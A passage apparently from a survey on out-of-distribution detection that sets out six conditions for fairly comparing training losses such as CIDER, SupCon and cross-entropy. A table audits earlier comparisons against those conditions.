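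None of the three kinds of training confines features to a sphere, so the study doesn't show where CIDER or SupCon networks would fall. Its main lesson for comparing losses is that a score chosen for a collapsed network may work poorly on a looser one. Comparing CIDER and cross-entropy under the same KNN score can therefore mislead if another score suits the cross-entropy network better. On ImageNet-1K, for example, KNN is five points worse than MSP on near-OOD images.

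### What an even comparison has to hold fixed

The studies above suggest six conditions for a fair test of a loss.

1. Training effort. Each loss should get the same budget, including the number of altered views per image. An equal number of epochs isn't always fair, since Haas and colleagues found that normalized networks needed far fewer than standard ones. It is better to let each loss use its best length within a common limit. Vaze and colleagues retrained one open-set method with a tenth of its original 10,000 epochs or less, and it did much worse than its published results.
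2. Augmentation and regularization. AugMix alone gained four points for cross-entropy on ImageNet-1K, and label smoothing can either raise or lower AUROC depending on the score.
3. Network and layer. A projection head adds parameters and offers a second place to measure distances. Cross-entropy should get the same choice of layers, and ideally a version with a head of its own.
4. Score. Every network should face the same set of scores, with the choice among them made on validation data.
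5. Tuning data. The settings of the loss and the score need the same number of trials on the same validation images, none of which may come from the OOD test sets.
6. Repeated runs. Both sides need several seeds, and the paper should report the spread for both.

The table checks the original comparisons against three of these conditions. Where the two methods differ, it lists the newer loss first.

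| Comparison | Source | Epochs | Score | Settings chosen on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER and SupCon, CIFAR-100 | Ming and colleagues | 500 and 500 | same | OOD test images (CIDER's α) |
| CIDER and cross-entropy, CIFAR-100 | Ming and colleagues | 500 and 200 | KNN and MSP | OOD test images (CIDER's α) |
| SupCon and cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | Sun and colleagues | 500 and 100 | same | separate validation procedure (k) |
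| SupCon and cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | Sehwag and colleagues | 500 and 500 | same | no detection setting to choose |

CIDER's comparison with SupCon is the closest to fair. The two networks were trained on the same schedule and evaluated with the same scores, and the improvement in FPR95 is far larger than the variation between runs. CIDER's advantage over SupCon on far-OOD images with CIFAR-100 as the ID data is therefore credible, even though α was chosen on test images.

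The comparisons with cross-entropy are weaker. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the SupCon network processed ten times as many images as the cross-entropy network, which could explain some of its gain. In Sehwag and colleagues' better-matched comparison, SupCon still did better with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, but it had almost no advantage with CIFAR-100 when each network used whichever novelty score worked better for it.

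The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues meets more of the conditions, with shared test sets, separate validation images and three runs on the smaller datasets. However, they tuned the scores but mostly not the losses, and they didn't include plain SupCon. Genç and colleagues tuned the losses and ran five seeds, but they used a different score for each family and didn't test any hyperspherical loss.

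A study with more runs can detect smaller differences. If two methods both vary as much as CIDER's FPR95 did on CIFAR-100 (a standard deviation of 2.0 points), the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points with three runs each and about 1.3 with five. It would take about eight runs per method for a true gain of two points to equal two standard deviations.
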